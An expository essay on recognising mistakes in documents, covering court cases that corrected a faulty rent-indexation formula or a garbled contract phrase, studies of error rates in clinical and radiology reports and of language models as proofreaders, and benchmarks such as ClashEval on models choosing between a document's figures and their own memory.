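The mistake in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *MonSolar IQ Ltd v Woden Park Ltd* (2021) was in a formula, so its effects can be worked out exactly. In July 2013, Woden Park let 15 acres near Cardiff to MonSolar for a solar farm, for 25 and a half years. The rent started at £15,000 a year, and every July the parties had to recalculate it using the Retail Prices Index (RPI), an official measure of consumer prices:

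new rent = last year's rent × (RPI this May ÷ RPI in May 2013)

Last year's rent already includes the inflation up to last year, but the fraction then adds all the inflation since 2013. The High Court judge who first heard the case illustrated this with inflation of 5% a year. The rent rises by 5% at the first review, to £15,750. At the second it rises by 10%, to £17,325, and at the third by 15%, to £19,923.75. (He added the percentages for simplicity; with compounding, the increases are slightly larger.) A rent that kept pace with prices would be about £17,364 by then.

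A normal clause applies one year's inflation at each review, so it has applied 24 years' worth by the last full year of the lease. If prices rise at a steady rate, this formula applies one year's worth at the first review, two at the second, three at the third and so on, which adds up to 300 years' worth over the same period. MonSolar calculated that if inflation matched its average over the previous 20 years, the rent would be just over £76 million by year 25, compared with less than £30,000 under a normal clause. Woden Park preferred to assume 1% inflation, which gives £380,660.

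The judgment itself may contain a slip, though not one that affects the decision. It gives the average inflation rate as 2.855%, but 300 increases at that rate take the rent to about £70 million. A rate of 2.885% gives £76.2 million, which suggests that somebody mistyped a digit, unless MonSolar's calculation had a feature that the judgment leaves out.

By the time of the appeal, the court could also look at what had actually happened. The first three columns below come from the court's figures, and the last shows the result of applying a normal clause to the same index.

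| Review in July | RPI in May | Rent under the formula | Rent in line with RPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 255.9 | £15,354 | £15,354 |
| 2016 | 262.1 | £16,644 | £15,726 |
| 2018 | 280.7 | £20,311 | £16,842 |
| 2020 | 292.2 | £27,461 | £17,532 |

Prices rose by 1% in the year to May 2020, and the rent rose by 16.9%.

Mr Feakins was the sole director of both companies and signed the lease for both. He had set up MonSolar to hold the lease so that he could sell it together with the planning permission and the offer of a grid connection. Other people had since taken control of MonSolar. Both sides agreed that the formula was unambiguous but disputed whether it was a mistake.

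Lord Justice Nugee, with whom the other two judges agreed, called it "about as plain a case of such a mistake as one could find". People normally link a rent to a price index so that the two move together, and it would be odd to choose an index for any other purpose. If the RPI were discontinued, the lease also required a replacement calculation to "reflect increases in the cost of living on a similar basis", which suggests that the original was supposed to do so too.

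He found the results arbitrary as well as large. The formula makes the final rent depend on when inflation occurs. If prices rise by 10% in the first year and then stay level for two years, the third review takes the rent to £19,965. If they stay level for two years and rise by 10% in the third, the rent reaches only £16,500, although total inflation is the same. The rent also keeps rising after prices begin to fall, until the index drops back to its 2013 level. Nugee could think of no reason why anybody would want this.

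The mistake also had a believable explanation. A drafter can multiply the original rent by all the inflation since the start, or multiply last year's rent by last year's inflation. This drafter had taken the rent from one method and the inflation from the other. A textbook on drafting leases warned against exactly this error, and an Australian court had corrected a similar one in 2000. The lease also contained other signs of careless drafting. A court does not need to know how a mistake arose, but an explanation like this makes it easier to conclude that there was one, as recognizing a known kind of slip does for any reader.

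### Two corrections with one result

MonSolar proposed to correct the formula by multiplying the original £15,000 by inflation since May 2013. The High Court judge preferred to multiply the previous year's rent by inflation since the previous May. He thought only his version would compound, and gave reasons for choosing it.

The two corrections always give the same rent, because the index compounds. If something costs £100 and prices rise by 2% a year, it costs £102 after one year and £104.04 after two. Multiplying £100 by 104.04/100 gives £104.04, and so does multiplying £102 by 104.04/102. MonSolar's lawyers pointed this out, and the judge acknowledged it in a second judgment a week later. The landlord's lawyer accepted on appeal that two corrections with the same effect do not make the right correction unclear.

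A reader can't tell from the lease which method the drafter had in mind, but doesn't need to, because the tenant owes the same amount either way. The invoice is different because its two possible corrections lead to different payments.

### The landlord's arguments

Woden Park argued that the court should not look at the formula's effects, because the rent was the price of the lease and a high price is no evidence of a mistake. It relied on *Arnold v Britton*, in which the Supreme Court had warned judges not to use commercial common sense to undervalue the words of a contract. Nugee replied that this warning concerns the choice between possible readings of a clause. It matters less when a party claims that the drafter wrote the wrong thing, because the court must then decide whether the words reflect what the parties intended. He agreed that a high price proves nothing, but held that a court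 may consider whether the formula's results are irrational.

The landlord also suggested that the formula might have been deliberate, perhaps because the tenant got a concession elsewhere in return or because the starting rent was below the market rate. Nugee thought that either reason might explain a clause that favoured the landlord, but not one whose results depended on the order of good and bad years.

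Woden Park also argued that a landlord would hardly object to a formula so much in its favour. But the clause was bad for the landlord too. MonSolar was a new company that existed only to hold the lease, and it would pay no rent until somebody built a solar farm. No well-advised buyer would take on the project with this formula in the lease.

The landlord also argued that the tenant could leave before the rent became unbearable, because the lease let it do so at any time on six months' notice. The High Court judge accepted that some tenants might think this protection adequate. But leaving would mean dismantling the solar farm, and the right to leave did not make the formula rational.

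On the second half of the test, Woden Park argued that even if the formula was wrong, the right correction was unclear, because the parties might have intended a rent that could rise but never fall. The lease gave this some support. It defined the revised rent as "the increased Rent" and required the tenant to pay any shortfall after a late review, but did not provide for the landlord to refund an overpayment. Nugee accepted that the drafter expected rents to rise, as almost anybody in Britain would have in 2013. But that didn't mean the lease was meant to forbid a fall, which a drafter can easily do in one line. Leaving that line out would be a separate mistake, and nothing showed that anybody had made it.

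### The objection that courts rescue people from bad bargains

A court released MonSolar from a ruinous rent that it had agreed to in plain words. If courts can do this, a party who regrets part of a contract can hire a lawyer to call that part a mistake, and nobody can rely on what they have signed.

Judges do not treat unfairness to one side as evidence of a mistake. Lord Hoffmann observed that an outsider cannot tell whether a one-sided term was agreed in exchange for a concession elsewhere or was simply a bad bargain. Nugee adopted a distinction from an earlier case, under which a "nonsensical or absurd" result points to a mistake but a "commercially unattractive and even unreasonable" one does not.

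The chalet tenants in *Arnold v Britton* argued that the landlord's reading of a clause offended commercial common sense. A county court agreed, but three higher courts in turn did not, according to the Estates Gazette's *Arnold v Britton and others*. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess a bargain as it looked on the day the parties made it, and should not search for drafting flaws in a clause as an excuse to depart from it. Lord Hodge, one of the majority, also considered whether the clause contained a drafting mistake, but found that neither the mistake nor the right correction was clear.

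The landlord in *MonSolar* could reasonably ask why its contract was different. In the Estates Gazette article *Correcting obvious mistakes in documents*, the property law consultant Allyson Colby asks the same question on behalf of the chalet owners. The size of the sums can't explain the difference, because both clauses lead to impossible sums.

A better answer is that the chalet clause was a gamble on inflation that the tenants could have won, while the solar formula cannot keep rent in line with prices after the first year unless prices hardly change. It is also obvious how to correct the solar formula, but not the chalet clause. If the chalet clause's 10% a year was a mistake, the right term might have been a lower rate, an increase every three years or a cap at the landlord's actual costs, which lead to very different bills.

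This defence is weaker for the four chalet leases that switched to annual increases around 2000, when inflation was low. The Supreme Court explained three of them by noting that the tenant who agreed to the change had close links to the landlord and later transferred the lease. It regarded the fourth as merely improvident. In *MonSolar*, the landlord and tenant had even closer links, but these counted in favour of finding a mistake, because Feakins needed a lease that he could sell.

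The courts also treated similar clues differently. The UK Supreme Court read "proportionate part" in the chalet leases as only describing the purpose of the charge, so it did not matter that the sums would far exceed any such share of the landlord's expenses. In *MonSolar*, the court relied partly on a phrase about the cost of living to conclude that the formula had failed in its purpose. The two decisions apply the same test, and the results are probably consistent for the 21 leases that had annual increases from the start. For the other four, the reply to the objection has a drawback, because a court that refuses to rescue people from bad bargains will sometimes also enforce a real mistake.

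The majority seems to have been uneasy about the outcome. It said it hoped the landlord and tenants would agree on a fair amendment, and suggested there might be a strong case for extending the laws against unreasonable service charges to fixed ones.

### A garbled phrase that divided twelve judges

Judges can also agree that a phrase is wrong but disagree about how to correct it. In *MAK Tech. v. Anyvision* (2022), decided by the New York Appellate Division, First Department, MAK claimed a $1.25 million fee for referring an investor to Anyvision, an Israeli firm. The three-year term of their agreement had expired before the investment took place in July 2021, so MAK's claim depended on the phrase "the with affect as of the date hereof", which it read as restarting the term.

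Three of the five judges found more than one reasonable way to make the phrase grammatical. The New York Appellate Digest's *The Typographical Error in the Contract Rendered a Crucial Sentence Ambiguous* reports that the three would not choose between the corrections without evidence from outside the contract. The other two thought the meaning was clear.

The New York Court of Appeals (2024), the state's highest court, reversed that decision by four votes to three. The New York Appellate Digest's *The Court of Appeals Majority Held the Appellate Division and the Dissent* (2024) quotes the majority's reasoning that a reader only has to delete a stray "the" and change "affect" to "effect" to get "with effect as of the date hereof", which has no bearing on the length of the term. The other proposed correction, "with the Effective Date as the date hereof", would implicitly restart the term.

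On the noisy-channel model, the majority has the better argument because its correction requires only two very common slips, while the rival reading requires someone to have turned "Effective Date" into "affect" and scrambled the words around it. The rival reading also requires the parties to have extended a valuable agreement in a passing phrase, which they are unlikely to have intended. Still, after reading full legal arguments from both sides, six judges across the two courts thought the phrase had only one reasonable reading and six did not. An assistant that finds the answer obvious after reading one paragraph should bear that disagreement in mind.

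### What carries over to an assistant

Suppose MonSolar had uploaded its lease in 2020 and asked how much rent it owed. An assistant that applied the formula as written would answer £27,461, and one that corrected the formula without saying so would answer £17,532. In either case, MonSolar would not learn from the answer that the amount was open to dispute, and that dispute later went before two courts.

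The assistant can use much of the courts' method. It can run the solar formula over several years and at different rates of inflation, which exposes the problem much faster than rereading the wording. It can check whether the lease states the clause's purpose elsewhere, and consider whether a common drafting slip could explain the mistake. Then it can work out each plausible correction and see whether they produce different sums. It should correct only the mistake it has found, because adding a rule that the rent could never fall, for example, would be writing a new term.

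The assistant also needs to make the other side's case. A judge hears from both parties, and in *MonSolar* one of them caught the judge's own error about the two corrections. An assistant usually hears from one person, who may want the clause to be wrong. Before it tells a tenant that a rent clause is a mistake, it should look for whatever the landlord would point to, such as a low starting rent or a right to leave early.

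A lease is an operative document, so only the parties or a court can change what it requires, and an AI assistant cannot settle what anybody owes under it. When an English court corrects a clause by interpretation, it holds that the clause had the corrected meaning all along. The assistant therefore cannot safely tell a tenant that the literal sum is owed until a judge rules otherwise. It can give both the literal and the corrected sums and explain why they differ. The answer may also depend on the jurisdiction, since an Australian court might insist on rectification where an English court would interpret.

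An assistant should not treat a court's refusal to correct a term as proof that the parties intended it. The court may have found only that the mistake, or the right correction, was not clear enough to justify changing someone's legal obligations. An assistant needs much less evidence than that to ask whether a term is a mistake.

An assistant can ask for evidence that a court interpreting a contract will not consider. Courts exclude negotiations to keep litigation cheap and predictable, but that reason doesn't apply to a private conversation about a lease. If the user has the emails in which the parties discussed the rent, or last year's version of the agreement, these may show within minutes what the parties meant. They would also be the main evidence in a claim for rectification or reformation. If both parties agree that the clause is wrong, they can sign an amendment, which is far easier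 before the disputed rent falls due.

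## What studies of clinical records show

An assistant needs some idea of how often medical records are wrong before it reads one. Researchers have counted natural errors, which arise in ordinary work, and tested people and software on seeded errors, which the researchers inserted. The rates for natural errors range from less than one report in a thousand to more than four notes in ten. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error and what they could compare the text with.

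### Dictated notes

The best check on a dictated note is a recording of the dictation. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues used recordings of 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health care organisations. Speech-recognition software turned each dictation into a draft, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. For the study, a medical or pharmacy student replayed each recording at different speeds and typed out what the doctor had said. Annotators compared this transcript with the software's draft, the edited draft and the signed note.

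| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 96.3% | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58.1% | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 42.4% | 7.8% |

Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how somebody reads the note and so affect the patient's care. In one draft, the software changed a 17-year-old's age to 70. In another, it put "no" in front of a bile duct obstruction that the doctor had reported, and in a third it replaced Rapamune, which transplant patients take, with the heart drug verapamil.

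Both reviewers missed some errors. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", which means as needed. The software dropped "PRN" and nobody put it back, so the signed note called for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient needed it. Sixteen signed notes still had the marks that transcriptionists leave when they cannot make out a word, so some doctors were evidently signing without reading closely.

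Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors but only 91% of the clinically significant ones. This small difference makes sense, because anyone can see that "cereal high resolution anoscopy" should begin with "serial", but a dose of verapamil looks like any other line in a medication list. Where hospitals review notes this way, an error in a signed note has usually looked right to both the transcriptionist and the clinician who signed it.

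A recording shows only what a doctor said, so these figures are mainly counts of copying errors. A slip in dictation, like the Minnesota urologist's, would have matched the recording. The counts are probably also too low, because in a sample of 33 notes each annotator missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

The article itself appears to contain two errors. It reports 129 notes with errors after the transcriptionist's edits, or 58.1%, but 129 is 59.4% of the 217 notes. The counts for the three types of note add up to 126, which is 58.1%, so "129" is almost certainly a slip. The article also gives two figures for the number of errors in office notes at that stage, 239 and 128. An error rate and an average per note both fit 239, but they were presumably calculated from it, so they aren't independent evidence. The total for all notes and a breakdown by type of error both fit 128, which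 makes it the better guess, though only the original annotations could settle the question.

An AI scribe drafts a note from a recording of the whole consultation. Because it selects and rewords what people said instead of transcribing it, it can make errors that dictation software cannot, so these rates don't apply to its notes.

### Mistakes that patients noticed

Patients can catch errors that no recording would reveal. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues asked patients at three US health systems whether they had ever found a mistake in their visit notes, apart from spelling and typing errors. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had. About 42% of those considered the worst mistake they found serious.

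This figure is a share of patients, and the share of notes with a mistake must be lower. Among people who had read only one note, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Bell and colleagues say their rate exceeds the 7% reported for speech-recognition documents, evidently by Zhou and colleagues. But the 7% is a rate of errors per 100 words, so the two can't be compared.

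One patient found a tenfold error in the dose for an infusion. Another had a history of "DCIS", an early form of breast cancer, but it appeared in a note as "disseminated cancer", and a second doctor sent condolences. A doctor advised a pregnant patient to have an abortion, believing that the sac had reached 25 mm with no visible embryo. The patient looked up the ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm. Of 356 patients who described a very serious mistake in enough detail to classify, 23 had found another patient's information in their notes and 12 had found the wrong side of the body recorded, including the wrong eye for an upcoming operation.

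Nobody checked these accounts against the records, and some probably reflect disagreements with a doctor. How much to trust a patient's word depends on the subject. A woman knows which breast has the lump, so she can catch a mistake that her doctor believes and would confirm if asked. She is less able to judge a diagnosis, and she has no special knowledge of what the doctor meant.

Other surveys of patients have the same weakness. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* reports that 79 of 445 people (17.8%) had noticed errors in their records. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* reports that about half of 3,131 mental health patients in Sweden had found one. Roughly two in five of the Swedish patients who found an error or omission did nothing about it, so a record can stay wrong long after somebody has noticed.

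### Wrong sides

The most relevant figure for the kidney report is how often radiologists name the wrong side. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. Each report answered one or more orders in which another doctor had named a side. A radiologist compared the reports with the orders and found a wrong side in 120 reports, or 1.2%. The rate was 1.47% for reports covering several orders and 0.57% for those covering only one.

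The order is a useful check because it is written before the report. But an order for a chest X-ray covers both sides of the body, so if a radiologist writes "left rib" for "right rib", the mistake goes undetected. The order itself can also be wrong. The radiologist who judged the reports did not look at the images and treated every ambiguous case as correct, so the true error rate may be higher. A second radiologist independently judged 500 of the reports and disagreed about only one.

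Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, give a rate 20 times lower. Among 571,264 reports from a hospital in Wuhan, China, they put the rate of wrong sides at 0.06% and the rate of all the errors they counted at 4.19%. Many of those reports presumably did not depend on a side, which would explain part of the gap. But the figures are also inconsistent. Experts found 506 errors, including 35 wrong sides, in 1,000 reports that were reportedly selected at random. At the rates for the whole set, 1,000 random reports should contain about 42 errors and probably one wrong side or none. Either the selection was not random or the rates for the whole set miss most of the errors.

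An assistant can take from this that a wrong side is rare, somewhere between one report in 80 and one in 1,600.

### Models on seeded errors

Early tests of language models as proofreaders used deliberately inserted errors. In 2024, Gertz and colleagues inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. The Radiological Society of North America's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) lists the types as omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, left-right mix-ups and "other". OpenAI's GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors. Two senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, and less senior radiologists averaged 80%, according to *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

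Researchers who seed a report with errors know what it said before, so they have a better answer key than anyone who judges a finished report from the outside. But the test contains only errors that somebody thought to insert, and far too many of them. Half of the reports that GPT-4 read had at least one seeded error.

In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) inserted 397 errors into 100 reports and left another 20 unchanged. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, found 88% of the errors overall but only 76% of the mismatches between the findings and the impression, the type of error in the kidney report. Four models made a total of 80 checks of the unchanged reports and raised only one false alarm.

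That result depends heavily on the reports used. Radiologists had written them for the study, basing them on real ones, and three readers had checked that they contained no other errors. The researchers also did not count a model's suggested improvements as false alarms. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a data set even further from hospital practice. GPT-4 wrote 1,656 of its chest reports, and half of those contained errors.

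Errors are much harder to find in unaltered reports than in reports with deliberately added errors. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on both. According to AuntMinnie, it found 84% to 89% of the added errors, depending on the type. The researchers then gave it 10,000 unaltered reports on head scans that physicians had considered free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 real errors, but only about one in 20 of its flags was correct. The researchers thought that 14% of the false alarms might still be useful to a radiologist.

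### o3 on 1,000 real reports

Some of the same researchers later tried to reduce the false alarms. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of US hospital records, without inserting any errors. The reports covered X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI in equal numbers. Their main model was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, which they used in three pipelines.

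In the simplest pipeline, o3 received the whole report and a single prompt to find errors and rule out false alarms. In the two-pass pipeline, a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, first extracted the findings and the impression, dropping the headers, clinical history and notes on technique. Then o3 did the same combined task on the extracted text. The three-pass pipeline kept the extraction but split o3's task between two prompts. In response to the first, o3 listed candidate errors. In response to the second, it re-examined each candidate in context and discarded those that were acceptable in ordinary practice.

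Two physicians judged every flagged report, and two radiologists made the final decisions.

| Pipeline | Flagged reports with a real error | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 0.063 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 0.079 |
| Extraction, detection, verification | 14 | 74 | 0.159 |

The three-pass pipeline found every error the others found, with fewer than half as many false alarms as the single prompt. It was also cheaper to run. If a radiologist takes a minute to check each flag, the pipeline saves about $500 per 1,000 reports. But about five in six of its flags were still false.

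In one false alarm, o3 flagged a contradiction in a pelvic scan report because the radiologist saw no masses in the "low pelvis" but described cancer deposits in the pelvic bones. A radiologist would understand that the first statement refers to the pelvic cavity, which holds organs such as the bladder, and the second to the bones around it, so the two are compatible. The model made this mistake in the first two pipelines, and the verification step in the third removed it.

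Another report had "chest removal" in its header and "chest tube removal" in its body. The single-prompt pipeline flagged the difference, and the researchers scored this as a false alarm because they were not looking for typing errors. The flag was correct, since the header was missing a word, but it was nearly useless because no doctor would take the header literally. The other two pipelines removed the header before passing the report to o3.

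The researchers also classified 30 of the false alarms that survived all three passes. In 16 of them, the model had flagged acceptable wording in favor of another term. In 13, it had flagged a discrepancy that the text did not support, for example by comparing statements about different things.

Nobody reviewed the reports that the pipelines did not flag, so the 14 errors are a minimum and the sensitivity is unknown. The pipelines could have found 14 of 15 errors, for example, or 14 of 50. The researchers had also excluded reports that the database marks as erroneous, so the reports they tested contained fewer errors than the hospital's full set.

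The researchers scored a candidate as false if they could not confirm it from the images, so some of the 74 false alarms may have been real errors, and they regard 0.159 as a lower bound. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.090 to 0.252. The gain depended on the model. With o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the three-pass pipeline had a positive predictive value of only 0.081.

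### Why most flags were false

About one in ten of Qwen3's flags on the Kunming reports was false, because most reports are sound. With a less specific checker, a much larger share of flags is false. Kim, Lee and colleagues give the example of a very sensitive model with 90% specificity, checking reports of which 1% contain an error. Among 1,000 reports, the model catches essentially all 10 that contain an error, but it also flags 10% of the 990 sound ones, which is 99 reports. There are about ten false alarms for each real error, and the positive predictive value is 10 in 109, or 9%.

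The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table below applies it to a checker that catches every error.

| Reports that contain an error | Flags that are correct at 90% specificity | Flags that are correct at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
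| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The first row resembles a test with seeded errors, and the lower rows resemble conditions in a hospital. Only fewer false alarms or a higher base rate of errors would help, because this imaginary checker already catches every error and its sensitivity can't be improved.

Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both planted and naturally occurring errors. They took 889 correct X-ray reports and made a copy of each with one "left" or "right" reversed. On this combined set, 97.9% of the model's flags were correct. On 1,804 unaltered reports from another branch of the hospital, 18 of which named the wrong side, only 21.9% of its flags were correct.

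Most of the drop in the share of flags that were correct comes from the number of errors there were to find, which was 889 in the seeded test and 18 in the real one. The model found nearly the same share of the errors in both, 95% in the seeded test and 89% in the real one. The published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 889 sound reports in the seeded test, or 2%, and about 57 of the 1,786 in the real one, or 3.2%.

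About half of GPT-4o's mistakes on the real reports came from legitimate ways of writing, such as merging the descriptions of both sides. In nine of the 59 cases it got wrong, its reasoning was inconsistent. For example, it concluded that the side was correct but flagged the report anyway.

The researchers cut false alarms from 57 to seven by limiting GPT-4o to extracting the body parts and sides from each report. An ordinary computer program then compared these with the order, using rules that a radiologist had written. This combination still found 16 of the 18 errors.

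A second check can also correct the mistakes of an unreliable first one. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 898 reports that a commercial tool had flagged for possibly naming the wrong side of the body. Of these flags, 64% were wrong. A version of GPT-4 reviewed the same reports and judged 97.4% of them correctly from the text alone, and 98.3% when it also had the images.

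All these percentages are averages over strong and weak flags. An assistant should still take a plain contradiction seriously even though most flags are false, and it should not report a quibble as a contradiction.

### Tests with better results

Models have done far better in some tests on natural errors. Wang and colleagues could measure sensitivity as well as false alarms because their radiologists labelled every report, without seeing any model's output. Qwen3's positive predictive value was 0.90, compared with 0.159 for o3 in the three-pass pipeline.

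The difference in base rates explains only part of this gap. The error rate in the Kunming reports was 4.6%, about three times the 1.4% that o3 found. Even at 1.4%, Qwen3 would have raised about 14 correct flags for every 5 false ones.

How each study defined an error probably matters more. Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes, misnumbered conclusions and ambiguous punctuation, at least some of which would have counted as false alarms in the o3 study. They also did not need an image to confirm an error. Qwen3 was less reliable on errors that take more interpretation. When it reported a contradiction between the findings and the impression, it was wrong a quarter of the time.

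Even experts found it hard to agree on these errors. The two senior radiologists initially disagreed about 2% of the reports, or nearly 2,000, compared with 4,431 reports on their final list of those with errors. They scored 0.79 for agreement with each other, while Qwen3 scored 0.94 on the same scale for agreement with their final list. Qwen3's higher score is possible because discussion may have removed the radiologists' careless mistakes from the list, but "real error" here still partly means what two people agreed on.

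This evaluation also included newer models than most others. Before the main test, the researchers compared Qwen3 with GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 10,000 of the reports. They chose Qwen3 for its accuracy of 0.96, only slightly better than the score of about 0.95 that a checker would get by never flagging anything. On the full set, Qwen3 misjudged under 1% of the cases, compared with 4% in the earlier test. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so another group needs to confirm Qwen3's positive predictive value of 0.90. Qwen3 performed similarly well at a second hospital, but the same two radiologists labelled the reports there.

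The researchers also gave three radiologists 300 reports that all contained errors. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. The radiologists worked without the images or the patient's history, which they would have in practice. Because no report was error-free, the test could not measure who raises more false alarms.

Records of later changes give better evidence of what an author meant. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, had modified during their work. The researchers left out misdiagnoses, disputed cases and anything that would require rechecking the images. The remaining 1,551 errors were therefore mostly slips and copying errors, which a reader has some chance of recognising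 from the text.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found 89% of the errors in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85% and GPT-4 found 65%. But DeepSeek-R1 had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to suggest candidates when they compiled the list of errors. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but was more likely to see an error if DeepSeek-R1 could spot it.

On a smaller set, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors and senior radiologists found 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports, while the senior radiologists flagged none. If only 1% of reports contained an error, the model would raise about 30 false alarms for every eight errors it found. It also found 94% of the errors that the researchers had inserted into a set of English reports. This again suggests that inserted errors are easier to find, though the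 change of language makes the comparison uncertain.

Pan and colleagues studied an error checker in daily use at a hospital in Wuhan. It combines a database of rules with a smaller language model that they trained on 1.4 million reports. From July 2023, it alerted radiologists to possible errors within seconds of their submitting a report. The error rate in finished reports fell from 4.19% to 0.85%, and 44 of the 46 radiologists were satisfied with the checker. Software presumably did much of the counting, since nobody could read 1.4 million reports to measure the change. If the checker itself did the counting, both figures leave out any errors it could not recognise. It was weakest at detecting when a report named the wrong side of the body, finding 27 of the 35 such errors in the experts' sample.

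Few of these studies tested whether a model could tell what the author meant. In the Wenzhou study, a radiologist reviewed the corrections that the two best models proposed and accepted 95% of DeepSeek-R1's and 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These rates cover only errors that the models had correctly identified, and the collection excluded disputed reports and any that needed the images. A report that has "left" in one place and "right" in another, with no other clue to which is correct, would be a much harder test.

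## How models override correct text or repeat wrong text

A language model that reads a document draws on both the text and what it learned in training, and the two can disagree. Suppose a leaflet gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 45 mg, while most pages in the model's training data gave 30 mg. If the leaflet is wrong, the model may still repeat the 45 mg figure. If the leaflet is right, perhaps because the manufacturer has raised the limit, the model may still answer "30 mg", which is a false correction. The correction is also silent if the user never learns that the leaflet gave a different figure.

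Training gives a model an answer that could conflict with the document only for facts that other documents mention, such as drug doses and election results. A model has not learned which of a particular patient's kidneys has a mass. But it has learned what radiology reports and leases usually contain, and these expectations can also override the text.

### Altering documents by degrees

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both faults in six models of the time, using 1,294 questions with answers in a drug reference, news articles or Wikipedia pages. Each model answered first from memory, then with the relevant passage in its prompt. The researchers also made altered copies of the passages, in which they multiplied doses, sports records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically,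 so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 30 when the passage said 30 and to 45 when the passage said 45, but stayed with 20 when the passage said 3, 12 or 300. It resisted the larger changes and accepted the smallest, which would be the hardest for a patient to notice.

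| Model | Adopted an altered value when its memory was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave the right answer or one that matched neither source. All six were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth. The three models that reported probabilities were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. On the questions where this effect was strongest, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer lowered its chance of following the document by about 4.5 points. Both patterns fit the noisy-channel model.

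Adopting the altered value may not have been a mistake, since the standard prompt told the models to use the passage to answer the question, and a user who asks what a leaflet says wants the leaflet's figure. The failure lies in giving a suspicious figure without a warning. ClashEval recorded only which answer a model chose, so it can't show whether the model noticed the conflict. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes "compliance", in which the model simply follows the document, from "resolution", in which the model detects the disagreement and weighs the two sides.

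The test also makes trusting a document look more dangerous than it usually is, because most of the test's passages were false. Suppose a reference work is right 99% of the time and GPT-4o's memory is right 47% of the time, as it was on these questions. If their errors are independent, then in 10,000 questions the work will be right and the model wrong more than 5,000 times, and the reverse will happen fewer than 50 times. Even a model whose memory was right 98% of the time should trust the work over its memory unless something else about the passage looks wrong, because the work would be right and the model wrong about twice as often as the reverse.

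The answer key also contained at least one error. A published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. The entry presumably omits the minutes.

### Later tests of the same conflict

Much of the later work concerns retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model with the question. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 on questions they could answer correctly from memory. When given entirely false passages, each model changed its correct answer about 56% of the time, which resembles the ClashEval result. With clean passages, GPT-4o still changed its correct answers 38% of the time and Llama-3.1 42%, so the false content added only 15 to 19 percentage points. The rest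 came from having any passage at all, which may have distracted the models or led them to word the answer differently.

A model that is more accurate from memory does not always handle conflicting evidence better. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), Qwen3-32B was much more accurate from memory than DeepSeek-V3. When the evidence disagreed with the models' initial answers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 43 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 19, leaving DeepSeek-V3 more accurate. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to resist a false passage when their initial answer was right and accept a true one when it was wrong. GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models often kept a wrong answer despite accurate evidence.

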